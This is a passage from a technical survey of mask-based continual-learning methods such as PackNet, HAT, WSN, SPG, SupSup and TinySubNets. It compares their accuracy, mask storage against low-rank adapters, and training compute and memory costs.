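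|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42 | 30.87 | 29.33 | 39.23 | 28.42 |
| Birds | 22.57 | 24.95 | 25.72 | 30.42 | 36.76 |
| Cars | 13.97 | 15.75 | 18.08 | 22.97 | 56.42 |
| Flowers | 8.65 | 9.75 | 10.09 | 15.21 | 20.50 |

Learning without forgetting trains all the weights but is designed to keep the old tasks' outputs similar on the new data. Its ImageNet error rose by almost 11 points. PackNet's error on a task did not change once the weights were frozen, and with the higher pruning rate, its error was within 2.4 points of that of separate networks on all three new tasks.

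The ImageNet row shows a loss of accuracy that backward transfer doesn't measure. Pruning raised the error by 0.91 or 2.45 points before training on any new task began, so forgetting is zero only relative to the pruned network. A higher pruning rate lowers accuracy on the first task and raises it on later ones, and the user has to choose the rate without knowing what those later tasks will be.

Later tasks also do worse because fewer weights are free. The error on cars was 16.00% when that task came first after ImageNet, 18.34% when second and 19.91% when third. Mallya and Lazebnik suggest adding the hardest or least related task first, if the order is known.

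A new task may need few weights of its own. Pruning 90% of a new task's weights and retraining raised its error by only 0.5 to 2.1 points, while leaving the task with about 5% of the network's weights for itself. This result depends on good ImageNet features, which the frozen weights supply to every later task, so it is weak evidence about networks trained from scratch.

VGG-16 is known for having many redundant weights, but PackNet also worked on the more compact ResNet-50, where pruning by 50% raised the ImageNet error by only 0.45 points. Its errors on birds and cars were within 1.6 points of those of separate networks, and its error on flowers was lower, at 7.10% against 8.50%. Mallya and Lazebnik think that training fewer weights reduced overfitting on the small flowers dataset.

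### HAT: learned gates on units

Hard attention to the task, or HAT, learns how much of the network a task needs instead of using a fixed pruning rate. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, give every unit a gate for each task and multiply the unit's output by it. The gate for unit $i$ on task $t$ is

$$a_i^t = \sigma(s\,e_i^t)$$

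Training adjusts the number $e_i^t$ along with the weights. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $s$ controls how sharply the gate switches. With $s=400$, a value of $e=0.02$ gives a gate of about 0.9997 and $e=-0.02$ gives about 0.0003, so the unit is in effect either on or off.

A true on-off switch would have no useful gradient, so training could not adjust it. HAT therefore starts each pass through the data with $s$ close to zero, when all gates are about one half, and raises it steadily to 400 by the end. A steep sigmoid passes on a gradient only when $e$ is very close to zero, so the gates initially barely changed. Serrà and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the gradient by the steep sigmoid's slope and multiplying it by a scaled-up version of an ordinary sigmoid's broader slope.

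After each task, the method updates a cumulative mask. For each unit, it takes the larger of the new gate value and the old cumulative value:

$$a_i^{\le t} = \max(a_i^t,\; a_i^{\le t-1})$$

A unit that any task has used therefore keeps a value close to 1. When the next task begins, the gradient of the weight that carries unit $j$'s output to unit $i$ in the next layer becomes

$$g_{ij}' = \big[1 - \min(a_i^{\le t},\; a_j^{\le t})\big]\,g_{ij}$$

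Because of the minimum, HAT blocks a weight only if earlier tasks have used both of the units it joins. If an old task uses $i$ but not $j$, its gate for $j$ is zero, so the weight's input is zero. If it uses $j$ but not $i$, the gate for $i$ sets that unit's output to zero, whatever the weight contributes. Either way, the weight can change without affecting the old task. This works only because the gates also mask the forward pass. Without that mask, training a weight from a new unit into an old one would change the old unit's output.

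Because the gates are not perfectly binary, protected weights can still change. If both cumulative values are 0.99, the weight receives 1% of its normal update. A lower final value of $s$ makes the gates softer, which lets new tasks change the weights more but causes some forgetting.

A task could still switch on every unit and leave nothing for the next one. To discourage this, HAT adds a penalty $cR$ to the loss, where

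$$R = \frac{\sum_i a_i^t\,(1-a_i^{<t})}{\sum_i (1-a_i^{<t})}$$

The sums run over all gated units, and $a_i^{<t}$ is the cumulative value from earlier tasks. The numerator counts the unused units that the new task takes, and the denominator counts all unused units. Reusing an old unit adds almost nothing to the penalty. In a network of 100 units where earlier tasks use 60, a new task that uses 30 of those and ten new ones has $R = 10/40 = 0.25$. In an empty network, ten units would give only 0.1, so each new unit adds more to the penalty as the network fills up. The constant $c$, which Serrà and colleagues usually set to 0.75, sets the weight of the penalty.

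Serrà and colleagues trained HAT with plain gradient descent, which avoids the problems with momentum. The method can still be awkward to implement. *HAT-CL* (2023), which presents a software library for it, notes that in earlier versions users had to alter every layer's gradients by hand, which was error-prone and especially difficult in large transformers.

A later variant relaxes the protection when space runs short. Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *AdaHAT*, replace the cumulative maximum with a count of how many earlier tasks used each unit. If $n$ is the smaller count of the two units that a weight joins, its gradient is multiplied by

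$$\frac{r}{n+r}$$

With $r=0.1$, for example, a weight gets about 9% of its normal update if its units have each served one task, and about 2% if they have each served five. The value of $r$ is inversely related to HAT's sparsity measure $R$. While a new task is still taking up many of the free units, $r$ is small and the method behaves much like HAT. When few new units are available to the task, $r$ rises and old weights become easier to change, starting with those that the fewest tasks depend on.

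### Why masking whole units uses up capacity faster

Suppose old tasks have used half the units in each layer. HAT then blocks a quarter of the weights between two hidden layers, because only a quarter join two used units. More generally, if old tasks have used a share $u$ of the units in each layer, HAT blocks a share $u^2$ of these weights. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) uses a stricter rule, freezing every weight in a convolutional filter once an earlier task has used that filter. This blocks a share $u$ of the weights, which is half in this example.

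Either rule can protect weights that no task needs. A unit may have a thousand incoming weights of which only a hundred matter, and a mask on single weights can leave the other nine hundred free. HAT can also block a weight unnecessarily because its mask is cumulative. If task 1 uses unit $j$ but not $i$, and task 2 uses $i$ but not $j$, neither task depends on the weight between them. HAT still blocks that weight because both units have cumulative values close to 1.

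Mallya and Lazebnik compared pruning whole filters from VGG-16 with pruning individual weights. They could remove only about 30% of the filters without a large loss of accuracy on ImageNet, and 3,730 of the 4,000 filters they removed were in the last, fully connected layers. That left little room to learn new visual features in the earlier layers. With a single task added, filter pruning gave an error of 34.78% on cars, compared with 13.97% when they pruned half of the individual weights. On birds, the errors were 35.73% and 24.23%.

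Those results come from one pruning procedure, and learned gates can keep far fewer weights. When Serrà and colleagues tuned HAT to compress a network for a single task, it kept between 1% and 21% of the weights, depending on the task. Unit masks also take much less storage than weight masks. Pruning whole filters also lets the network compute the answers for all tasks in one pass. It sets the connections from new filters to old ones to zero, so old filters give the same output whichever task is running. With PackNet's weight masks, a filter's output depends on the task.

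### WSN: choosing which old weights to reuse

In PackNet, each new task has to use all the weights of every earlier task, whether they help or not. Winning subnetworks (WSN), which Haeyong Kang and colleagues introduced in 2022, selects which of those weights each new task reuses. *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in detail and extends it.

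Each weight has a second trainable number, a score that determines whether the current task uses it. In every layer, the method selects the $c$% of weights with the highest scores. The selection forms a forward mask $\mathbf{m}_t$, with a 1 for each chosen weight and a 0 for the rest, and only the chosen weights take part in computing the output. After each task, the method adds its selection to a cumulative mask $\mathbf{M}$, which contains a 1 for every weight that any task has chosen. Training then updates the weights $\theta$ by

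$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} \odot (1-\mathbf{M}_{t-1})$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A new task can select an old weight, but it can never change it. The weight's score, on the other hand, stays trainable, so a later task can drop a weight that doesn't help and choose a free one instead.

Like HAT's gates, the scores need a workaround. Selecting the top $c$% is all-or-nothing, so a small change in a score usually doesn't change the selection, and the score's gradient is zero. WSN uses a straight-through estimator, which ignores the selection step when calculating gradients and treats the score as if it affected the output directly.

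Keeping scores separate from weights also fixes a weakness of pruning by size. Frozen weights can't grow or shrink to reflect their value to a new task, so their size is a poor guide to whether that task should use them. And because WSN learns the selection during training, it doesn't need PackNet's separate rounds of pruning and retraining.

Backward transfer was zero in all of Kang and colleagues' task-incremental experiments, as expected when hard masks are used in both the forward and backward passes. On ten versions of a digit task with scrambled pixels, WSN's average accuracy was 94.84% when it selected 3% of the weights per task and 96.41% when it selected 30%. PackNet scored 96.37%, so choosing which weights to reuse made almost no difference to accuracy there, but it did save space. Ten separate selections of 3% would fill 30% of the network, while WSN used 19.87% of its capacity.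 On five different image datasets in sequence, WSN scored 93.41% when it selected 50% per task, compared with 92.81% for PackNet and 93.44% for separate networks.

### SPG: slowing updates instead of blocking them

Hard masks block every update to a protected weight, even a small one that would do no harm. *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning* (Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2023) introduces soft-masking of parameter-level gradient flow (SPG), which instead slows each weight's updates in proportion to its importance for earlier tasks.

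After training on a task, SPG runs the task's training data through the network once more and calculates the gradient of every weight without updating anything. In each layer it subtracts the mean gradient and divides by the standard deviation, which makes layers with large and small gradients comparable. If $z$ is the resulting value for a weight, the weight's importance is

$$\gamma = |\tanh(z)|$$

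The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so importance runs from 0 to 1. A gradient one standard deviation from the layer's mean gives an importance of 0.76, and two standard deviations give 0.96. Konishi and colleagues reason that if a weight has an unusually large gradient after training, changing it could easily push the network away from its solution.

This measure depends on the current state of the network, which later training changes, so SPG also reassesses old tasks after each new one. Since it no longer has their data, it runs the new task's images through the old tasks' output layers and measures how strongly each weight affects the sum of those outputs. For each weight, it then takes the highest importance found for any task and stores it if it exceeds the value already stored. SPG therefore keeps only one value per weight, $\gamma$, however many tasks it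 has learned. During the next task, it multiplies each weight's gradient by $1-\gamma$.

The new task's output layer has no importance values from earlier tasks, so it would learn much faster than the slowed layers below it. Training could then fit the task mainly through the output layer and leave the shared features undeveloped. To prevent this, SPG slows the whole output layer according to the average importance of the weights below it.

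The shared layers have no forward mask, so every task uses all of their weights. A new task can therefore use everything learned so far, but changing any weight can change the output of any old task, so some forgetting is possible. A soft mask reduces this forgetting in the two-weight model. Suppose again that task A has set $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$, and that task B needs an output of 3 for the input (1, 1). With gradient multipliers of 0.1 for $w_1$ and 1 for $w_2$, training ends at about $w_1=1.18$ and $w_2=1.82$. For task A's input (1, 0), the output is then 1.18 instead of the correct 1. Without the mask, it would be 2.

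If both multipliers were 0.1, training would end at $w_1=2$ and $w_2=1$, the same point as with no mask, but would take about ten times as many steps. A soft mask protects old tasks by shifting change toward less important weights, so it helps little if all the weights are about equally important. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, it doesn't pull weights back toward their old values, so even a heavily protected weight can change a lot if training lasts long enough.

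The importance formula also doesn't account for how difficult a task was. Because SPG rescales the gradients within each layer, even an easy task gives some weights high importance. If the rescaled gradients followed a bell curve, half the weights in a layer would have an importance above 0.59 after the first task. SPG keeps each weight's maximum importance across tasks, so these values can never fall. Soft masks therefore also use up capacity, although they slow learning gradually and never freeze a weight completely.

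### SPARS: frozen, restrained and free weights

SPARS, a 2026 method from Aldaajani and colleagues, combines a hard mask with a penalty on weight change. After each task it scores every weight by the square of its gradient, averaged over examples. The gradient can come from the log-probability of the correct label, as in elastic weight consolidation, or from the network's output for the class it considers most likely, which requires no labels. SPARS then divides the weights into three groups:

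- The highest-scoring weights, 200,000 per task in the task-incremental experiments, are frozen.
- Their immediate neighbors in the same convolutional filter remain trainable, but a penalty pulls them toward their old values. In a 3×3 grid of weights, the center weight has eight such neighbors.
- All other weights train freely.

All tasks share each group of protected weights, which grows as the method selects more weights for it. Tasks often select the same weights, which slows this growth. In a class-incremental experiment with ten tasks, the frozen and penalized weights together never exceeded 27% of the network. As in SPG, however, old tasks also depend on the weights that continue to train, because no forward mask removes later changes.

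Aldaajani and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs split into five tasks, and on Tiny ImageNet, split into ten. They report average incremental accuracy, which takes the average accuracy on all tasks learned so far after each stage and then averages over the stages. These are some of their task-incremental results:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
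|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 98.45 | 82.07 |
| SPARS | 89.35 | 61.61 |
| Replay with stored outputs (DER) | 93.40 | 51.78 |
| Replay with generated images (DGM) | 89.91 | 61.32 |
| WSN | – | 49.36 |
| SPG | – | 21.14 |
| Online elastic weight consolidation | 68.29 | 19.20 |

SPARS leads WSN by 12 points on Tiny ImageNet, but Aldaajani and colleagues copied the results for the other methods from earlier papers. Differences in training, and possibly in how those papers averaged accuracy, could explain part of the gap. SPARS leads replay with generated images by only 0.29 points, and several replay methods did better than SPARS on CIFAR-10.

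Their tests also cast doubt on how much the three groups contribute. In class-incremental experiments on Tiny ImageNet, removing the penalty on neighboring weights barely changed accuracy. The penalty's gradient was about 0.00138% as large as the ordinary loss's gradient, and more than 80% of the frozen weights were neighbors of other frozen weights. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting somewhat, though. When the number of weights frozen after each later task varied from 100,000 to 700,000, accuracy stayed between 36.02% and 36.14%, and forgetting between 14.60 and 15.86 points.

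The learning rates may also explain the results. Aldaajani and colleagues used 0.00001 for the shared layers and 0.9 for the output layer. At such a low rate, the shared weights would change slowly even without a mask.

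## How much must be stored for each task?

A masked network adds no weights for a new task, but it usually needs extra storage. Blocking updates to old weights requires one cumulative mask, which doesn't grow as tasks are added. Running an old task exactly as before requires a separate forward mask for that task, so storage grows with each task. If each task has a one-bit mask on every weight, the masks for 32 tasks take as much space as the network's own weights stored at 32 bits each. Some methods need far less, but in large models an uncompressed weight mask takes much more space than a typical low-rank adapter.

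### One mask to block updates, many to run old tasks

During training on task 50, a method with hard masks needs only a cumulative mask, with one bit per weight to record whether any of the first 49 tasks needs that weight. VGG-16, the network in the main PackNet experiment, has 537 MB of 32-bit weights without its output layer, so its cumulative mask takes 537/32, or about 17 MB.

SPG, by Konishi and colleagues, stores one importance value per weight, which also takes a fixed amount of space. At 32 bits each, these values are as large as the network, so they would take 537 MB for VGG-16. SPG uses no forward masks, so the only other thing it stores is an output layer for each task. Cumulative masks and importance values are needed only for further training, so a device that just runs the finished network can delete them.

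The system needs a forward mask every time it runs the corresponding task. If each task can use any combination of weights, recording which of $T$ tasks use a given weight takes $T$ bits. In a network with $b$ bits per weight, the masks therefore take up

$$\frac{\text{size of all masks}}{\text{size of the network}} = \frac{T}{b}$$

With 32-bit weights, each task's mask takes up 3.1% as much space as the network. For VGG-16, masks for 100 tasks would take about 1.7 GB, more than three times the size of the network. SPG's importance values take less space than separate masks once there are more than 32 tasks, although SPG doesn't guarantee that old outputs stay the same.

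### Cheaper records: nested masks and unit masks

PackNet can store its masks more compactly because each task uses all the weights that earlier tasks kept. A weight kept by task 3 is used in every later task but not in tasks 1 or 2. PackNet can therefore label each weight with the task that kept it, and run task 3 by setting every weight with a higher label to zero. For $N$ tasks, a label takes $\log_2 N$ bits, rounded up.

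Mallya and Lazebnik calculate that storing a task label for each weight takes about 17 MB for two tasks and 34 MB for four. Doubling the number of tasks adds one bit per weight, so 100 tasks would need seven bits, or about 117 MB. Their four-task network, with all its output layers, took 595 MB, compared with 2,173 MB for four separate networks. Their software stored each label in a full byte because the programming library lacked a smaller format, so the labels took 134 MB for any number of tasks up to 256.

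At the pruning rates in those experiments, however, VGG-16 could not hold 100 tasks. If the first task keeps half the weights and each later one keeps a quarter of what is left, fewer than a million weights are free after 16 tasks and none after about 64. The labels also wouldn't work for WSN, because each task can use a different subset of the old weights.

HAT saves space because its masks have one gate per unit rather than one per weight. Serrà and colleagues tested it on a network with three convolutional layers of 64, 128 and 256 filters and two fully connected layers of 2,048 units each, for a total of 4,544 units. These sizes imply about 6.5 million weights, excluding the output layers. A one-bit mask on the weights would take 812 kB per task, while the gates take 18 kB as 32-bit numbers, or 568 bytes if rounded to one bit each. The output layer for a ten-class task takes 82 kB, so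 the gates are a minor part of the storage each task adds.

The storage advantage of unit masks grows with the network's width, because a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs has $n^2$ weights but only $n$ units. But unit masks use up free capacity faster.

The table compares these records for VGG-16, which has 12,416 units outside its output layer. Sizes are in megabytes and exclude output layers and the original network.

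| What the system stores | 4 tasks | 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One cumulative hard mask (for training only) | 17 | 17 |
| SPG's importance values (for training only) | 537 | 537 |
| Gates on units, 32 bits each | 0.2 | 5 |
| PackNet's labels | 34 | 117 |
| A separate one-bit mask on the weights for each task | 67 | 1,678 |
| A full copy of the network for each task after the first | 1,611 | 53,163 |

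### SupSup: storing masks without the weights

*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) introduced SupSup, which learns only masks and never trains the network's weights. It sets each weight in a layer to $+c$ or $-c$ at random, where $c$ is a constant for that layer. For each task, it then learns a mask that keeps some of the weights and removes the rest. This works because a large random network contains so many subnetworks that some perform well.

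SupSup finds each mask with trainable scores, much as WSN does. When training ends, it stores the mask and discards the scores. Since the weights never change, learning a new task can't damage an old one, and SupSup needs no cumulative mask and never runs out of free weights. It doesn't have to store the weights either, because it can regenerate them from the random seed, the number used to start the random number generator.

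Wortsman and colleagues divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 100 tasks of ten classes each and gave the system the task label at test time. They used ResNet-50, which has about 25.6 million weights, and trained masks that kept different fractions of those weights.

| Method | Average accuracy | Total storage |
|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each task | 92.55% | 10,223 MB |
| SupSup, largest masks | 89.58% | 195 MB |
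| SupSup, medium masks | 88.68% | 101 MB |
| SupSup, smallest masks | 86.37% | 66 MB |
| BatchEnsemble | 81.50% | 125 MB |

A single ResNet-50 takes 102 MB, and the medium masks for 100 tasks fit in that space. Their accuracy is about four points below that of separate networks. The largest masks come within three points of separate networks and take about a fiftieth of the space those networks need. Wortsman and colleagues took the results for separate networks and BatchEnsemble from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gaps.

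A total of 195 MB is 1.95 MB per task, less than the 3.2 MB that a one-bit mask on 25.6 million weights would take. SupSup saves space by storing a 16-bit position for each weight it keeps, which takes less room than a one-bit mask if the task keeps fewer than 6.25% of the weights. Even the largest masks can keep no more than about 4%, because 1.95 MB has room for fewer than a million positions. The totals also include each task's normalization statistics.

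On 20 tasks from CIFAR-100, with a smaller network, SupSup reached 89.57% accuracy with 2.5 MB of storage. Using a separate network for each task reached 91.62% with 89.7 MB. Wortsman and colleagues then started each new task's scores from the average of all earlier masks instead of random values. This raised SupSup's accuracy to 91.66% without increasing the storage, so earlier masks can help with learning new tasks even though each task has its own mask.

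### Why one comparison gives SupSup 652 million parameters

Konishi and colleagues present SupSup's size very differently. For 100 ImageNet tasks on a small network, they list 652.0 million learnable parameters for SupSup, 9.0 million for HAT, 8.5 million for WSN and 8.6 million for the plain network with all its output layers.

The total follows from the layer sizes. The network is the same type as HAT's test network, with about 6.5 million weights outside its output layers. SupSup trains one score per weight for each of the 100 tasks, which makes 650 million scores, and the output layers add another two million weights. The scores would take 2.6 GB as 32-bit numbers, but SupSup reduces each one to a single bit when training on its task ends. The masks therefore take about 81 MB without compression, more than twice the plain network's 34 MB.

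WSN would also need 81 MB for 100 uncompressed masks on this network. Its parameter count of 8.5 million is slightly below that of the plain network, so it evidently leaves out both the masks and the scores. SupSup therefore appears about 77 times as large as WSN in the table, although their masks would take the same space. A count of trainable parameters is a poor measure of storage when some methods reduce those parameters to single bits and others keep them as full numbers.

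### A fixed-size store for masks

Wortsman and colleagues also tried to keep storage from growing with each new mask by putting the masks in a Hopfield network, a type of memory that encodes many binary patterns in one square matrix. The matrix defines an energy for every possible pattern, and each stored pattern has lower energy than the patterns around it, so a search that starts nearby and keeps lowering the energy can recover it. Storing another mask changes the numbers in the matrix but not its size.

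The matrix needs $d^2$ numbers for masks of length $d$, which rules out masks on weights. For a network with a million weights, the matrix would have a trillion entries. Wortsman and colleagues therefore masked the units of a network with two hidden layers of 2,048 units, so $d$ was 4,096. They tested the method on only five tasks, each requiring the network to distinguish two handwritten digits. After about 30 search steps on test images, the system usually recovered the right mask, and accuracy averaged 97.43% over 20 runs.

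The method shows that a system can recover a mask from a shared memory, but even on units, the matrix takes far more space than the masks it replaces. It has 16.8 million entries, or 67 MB at 32 bits each, while a plain list of five 4,096-bit masks takes 2,560 bytes. More tasks would not change this, because a Hopfield network can in theory store at most about $2d$ random patterns, which is 8,192 here, and a plain list of that many masks would take only 4.2 MB.

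### Compressing the masks

Compressing the masks with an ordinary lossless code is more practical. If a task uses only 5% of the weights, most entries in its mask are zeros, and long runs of zeros compress well. Kang and colleagues combine WSN's masks so that each weight has a string of bits showing which tasks use it. They split the strings into groups of seven bits and apply Huffman coding, which gives the most common groups the shortest codes. They report that this reduces the masks' size by about 78%.

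Their measure of storage, which they call capacity, adds the compressed masks to the weights that at least one task uses:

$$\text{CAP} = (1-S) + \frac{(1-\alpha)\,T}{32}$$

Here $S$ is the share of weights that no task uses, and $\alpha$ is the saving from compression, which Kang and colleagues set at 0.78. Each task's mask then takes about 0.69% of the size of a 32-bit network. The formula makes it possible to separate the masks from the weights in their results:

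| Tasks | Share of weights selected per task | Weights | Masks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digit tasks with scrambled pixels | 3% | 13.0% | 6.9% | 19.87% |
| 40 tasks from Tiny ImageNet | 10% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 48.65% |
| 100 tasks of handwritten characters | 5% | 11.1% | 68.8% | 79.85% |

The weights take up most of the space at ten tasks, but by 100 tasks the masks take up six times as much space as the weights, even after compression. Kang and colleagues say that mask storage grows more slowly than linearly because larger groups of bits compressed better. But with a fixed saving of 78%, their formula adds the same amount of storage for every mask.

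That fixed saving is also too optimistic for dense masks. If a task selects a share $p$ of the weights in no predictable pattern, a lossless code needs on average at least

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per weight. This is 0.19 bits at 3% and 0.47 bits at 10%. At 50% it is a full bit, so compressing such a mask saves nothing unless the selection has a pattern or overlaps with those of other tasks. Kang and colleagues nevertheless use the same 78% for settings that select from 3% to 70% of the weights.

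The WSN comparison also seems to overstate PackNet's storage, which it lists as 399.2% of the network's size at 100 tasks. Separate uncompressed masks would account for 312.5 points of this and the weights for the other 86.7. PackNet's own seven-bit labels would take 21.9% instead of 312.5%, bringing the total to about 109%. WSN would still be smaller, at 79.85%, but the gap would be about a tenth of the published one.

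### TinySubNets: shrinking the weights as well

*TinySubNets* (Pietroń, Faber and colleagues, 2024; conference version 2025) also compresses the weights. It groups each layer's weights into a small number of clusters and replaces every weight with the number of its cluster. With 16 clusters, each weight takes four bits instead of 32, and the method also stores a short table of the cluster values. If the loss of accuracy is too large, it doubles the number of clusters. The method also shares weights between tasks, prunes a little further after training on each task, and compresses the masks with Huffman coding.

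The table compares WSN with the version of TinySubNets that stores no old images. Storage is a percentage of the original 32-bit network's size.

| Tasks | WSN storage | WSN accuracy | TinySubNets storage | TinySubNets accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digit tasks with scrambled pixels | 77.73% | 96.41% | 22.65% | 96.63% |
| 10 tasks from CIFAR-100 | 99.13% | 76.38% | 17.62% | 75.21% |
| 5 different image datasets | 86.10% | 93.41% | 24.68% | 91.80% |
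| 40 tasks from Tiny ImageNet | 48.65% | 71.96% | 32.15% | 79.81% |

TinySubNets needed less storage than WSN in every comparison, and its accuracy ranged from 1.6 points below WSN's to almost eight points above. Much of the saving probably comes just from storing each weight in fewer bits. On the digit tasks, weights account for about 71 points of WSN's 77.73% storage. Storing each weight in four bits would cut that to about 9% and the total to about 16%, if accuracy held up. The table also uses WSN's most accurate setting for the digit tasks. With 5% of the weights selected per task, WSN needed 26.49% storage and scored 95.65%, one point lower than TinySubNets.

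Once the weights are this small, the masks make up a large part of the total. Pietroń and colleagues report that the masks took more space than the weights in three of five experiments and the same amount in a fourth. On CIFAR-100, the masks took 12.5% of the original network's size and the weights took 5.49%. Mask compression also varied widely. Compared with storing one bit per weight for each task, the masks were about 36% smaller on the five datasets, 60% smaller on CIFAR-100 and 84% smaller on Tiny ImageNet.

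There is also a limit to how few bits each weight can use. In a separate test on Tiny ImageNet, going from four bits to three lowered accuracy from 77.16% to 68.01%. Another version of TinySubNets also stores a few images from each task to determine which tasks should share weights. On Tiny ImageNet, this raised accuracy by only 0.29 points, to 80.10%, but increased total storage from 32.15% to 93.6%. Pietroń and colleagues expect pruning to become less effective over hundreds of tasks, so most of the saving would then come from reduced precision.

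### When is a mask smaller than new weights?

Growing the network can take less storage per task than masking, although masks have a reputation for needing less. PackNet does need less extra storage per task than progressive networks, as Mallya and Lazebnik note, but many newer growth methods add only a small fraction of a network per task, and a mask that covers every weight can take more space than that.

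Large language models commonly store their weights in 16 bits, so a one-bit mask takes 1/16, or 6.25%, of the model's size. A low-rank adapter of rank $r$ adds $2rn$ weights to a matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, so its share of the original matrix is

$$\frac{2rn}{n^2} = \frac{2r}{n}$$

With a rank of 8 and a width of 4,096, the adapter adds 0.39%, so the mask takes 16 times as much space. For a 14 GB model with seven billion parameters, a mask on all the weights would take 875 MB per task. Adapters would take about 55 MB if every matrix had this shape, and less if only some had them.

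The two take equal space when the mask's $n^2$ bits match the adapter's $2rn$ weights of $b$ bits each:

$$n^2 = 2rnb \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{n}{2b}$$

For $n=4{,}096$ and $b=16$, the break-even rank is 128, and an adapter of lower rank takes less space than the mask. The break-even rank rises with the width of the matrix, so at a given rank the adapter's advantage is larger in wider models. Storing the frozen model in fewer bits doesn't change the comparison, because it shrinks neither the mask nor the adapter.

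If compression makes the mask 78% smaller, the break-even rank falls to about 28. To take up no more space than a rank-8 adapter, a mask must average at most 1/16 of a bit per weight. By the formula for $H(p)$, an unpredictable mask can be that small only if it selects less than about 0.7% of the weights or more than about 99.3%.

The common claim therefore fails for separate masks on weights, but it can still hold for other kinds of mask. Gates on units need only $n$ bits for this matrix, 1/256 of what the rank-8 adapter needs. PackNet's labels start out large but grow slowly. At 100 tasks they would take 43.75% of a 16-bit model's size, slightly more than the 39% for 100 rank-8 adapters. After 112 tasks the adapters would take more space, if the model still had enough free weights to learn that many tasks.

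The size of a record is also a poor guide to how well the system performs. BatchEnsemble, the growth method in the ImageNet comparison, trains a network on the first task and freezes it. For each later task, it learns two short vectors per layer that rescale the layer's inputs and outputs. This adds about 0.23 MB per task, while SupSup's smallest masks take 0.66 MB. Yet SupSup was almost five points more accurate, and it took less space in total because it didn't store a trained network. At these rates, BatchEnsemble would take less total space only after about 240 tasks.

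## What does each strategy cost in training and inference?

The amount a method stores is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. A training step with a gradient mask usually takes as much computation as one without, because training calculates the full gradient before multiplying it by the mask. Adding a small trainable part to a frozen network saves a third to two thirds of the training computation, depending on where that part sits, and nearly all of the optimizer's memory. Growing the network requires a lot of computation when each new task has to run through everything added for earlier tasks, both in training and at inference.

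### One training step

Consider a layer with $n$ inputs, $n$ outputs and a weight matrix $W$. For each training example, a step performs three operations of about the same size:

- The forward pass calculates the layer's outputs, $z = Wx$, from its inputs $x$.
- The activation gradient, $W^\top\delta$, tells the layer below how its outputs affect the loss. Here $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$.
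- The weight gradient, $\delta x^\top$, gives the direction in which to change $W$.

The backward pass through a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ outputs computes two gradients, one for the inputs and one for the weights. Each takes about $n^2$ multiplications, so the backward pass takes twice as many multiplications as the forward pass. The optimizer then uses the weight gradient to update the weights. *SparCL* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same ratio to count operations.

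A mask on individual weights replaces the weight gradient with $m \odot (\delta x^\top)$. It saves no computation, because training computes all $n^2$ entries of $\delta x^\top$ before applying the mask. SPG, the soft-masking method of Konishi and colleagues, works this way. The mask needs one multiplication per weight for each batch, while the forward pass, the input gradient and the weight gradient each need one per weight for each example. With SPG's batches of 64 images, the mask adds about 0.5% to the work in a fully connected layer.

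Freezing a layer removes the need to compute its weight gradient, which is a third of the layer's training work. If there are trainable weights below the layer, as in a model with an adapter in every layer, this is the only saving, because the activation gradient must still pass through the frozen layer to reach them. If nothing below is trainable, the frozen layer needs only its forward pass, which is a third of the usual work. This is true of the old columns of a progressive network, because they contain no trainable weights and take no input from the new column.

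### The optimizer's memory

The difference in memory is larger. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, usually as 32-bit numbers, so each trainable weight needs eight bytes of optimizer state. That is 56 GB for a model with seven billion weights, and about 0.2 GB for an adapter with 0.4% as many (28 million).

| Memory in GB | Whole model, with a gradient mask | Frozen model plus adapter |
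|---|---|---|
| Model weights, 16 bits each | 14 | 14 |
| Adapter weights | – | 0.06 |
| Gradients, 16 bits each | 14 | 0.06 |
| Adam's running averages | 56 | 0.22 |
| One-bit mask | 0.9 | – |
| Total | 84.9 | 14.3 |

Both cases need further memory for activations, which grows with the batch size. Many training programs also keep a 32-bit copy of every trainable weight, which would add 28 GB for the masked model and 0.1 GB for the adapter.

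A masked method could avoid much of this by keeping running averages only for the weights it may change. If the mask freezes 90% of the model to protect earlier tasks, the averages for the remaining 700 million weights take 5.6 GB, and the mask can record which weights these are. With only 0.4% of the weights free to change, the optimizer would need no more memory than it does for the adapter. Ordinary optimizers don't work this way, though, because they store their averages in arrays the same shape as the weights. The saving also requires a hard mask that stays fixed throughout the task. SPG leaves most weights at least slightly trainable, so it would need nearly the full 56 GB.

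Methods that learn which weights to use can need even more memory. WSN trains a score for every weight, including the frozen ones, and with Adam these scores would take another 56 GB. SupSup never trains the weights, but its scores would also take 56 GB during training, even though the finished mask takes less than 1 GB.

### How much can sparse gradients save?

Saving time is harder than saving memory because processors multiply large, solid blocks of numbers much more efficiently than scattered entries. A structured mask, which covers whole rows or blocks of a matrix, lets training skip part of the weight gradient and compute the rest with an ordinary matrix multiplication.

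HAT's masks on units have some of this structure. Once half the units are in use, HAT freezes the quarter of the weights that run between used units, and sorting the units would gather those weights into one block. Skipping that block would save a quarter of the computation for the weight gradient, or a twelfth of the computation for the whole training step. Even a mask that froze every weight in the layer could save only a third of the step, because the forward pass and the activation gradient would still have to be computed.

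SparCL shows how little a gradient mask contributes even when its operations are easy to skip on paper. The method keeps most weights at zero throughout training, removes examples that the network finds easy, and masks the smaller gradients. It also replays stored images. Its gradient mask is mainly meant to save computation, though Wang and colleagues expect it to help preserve old knowledge too. They tested the components on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks, with a ResNet-18 that kept a quarter of its weights:

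| Components | Training operations, $\times 10^{15}$ | Memory |
|---|---|---|
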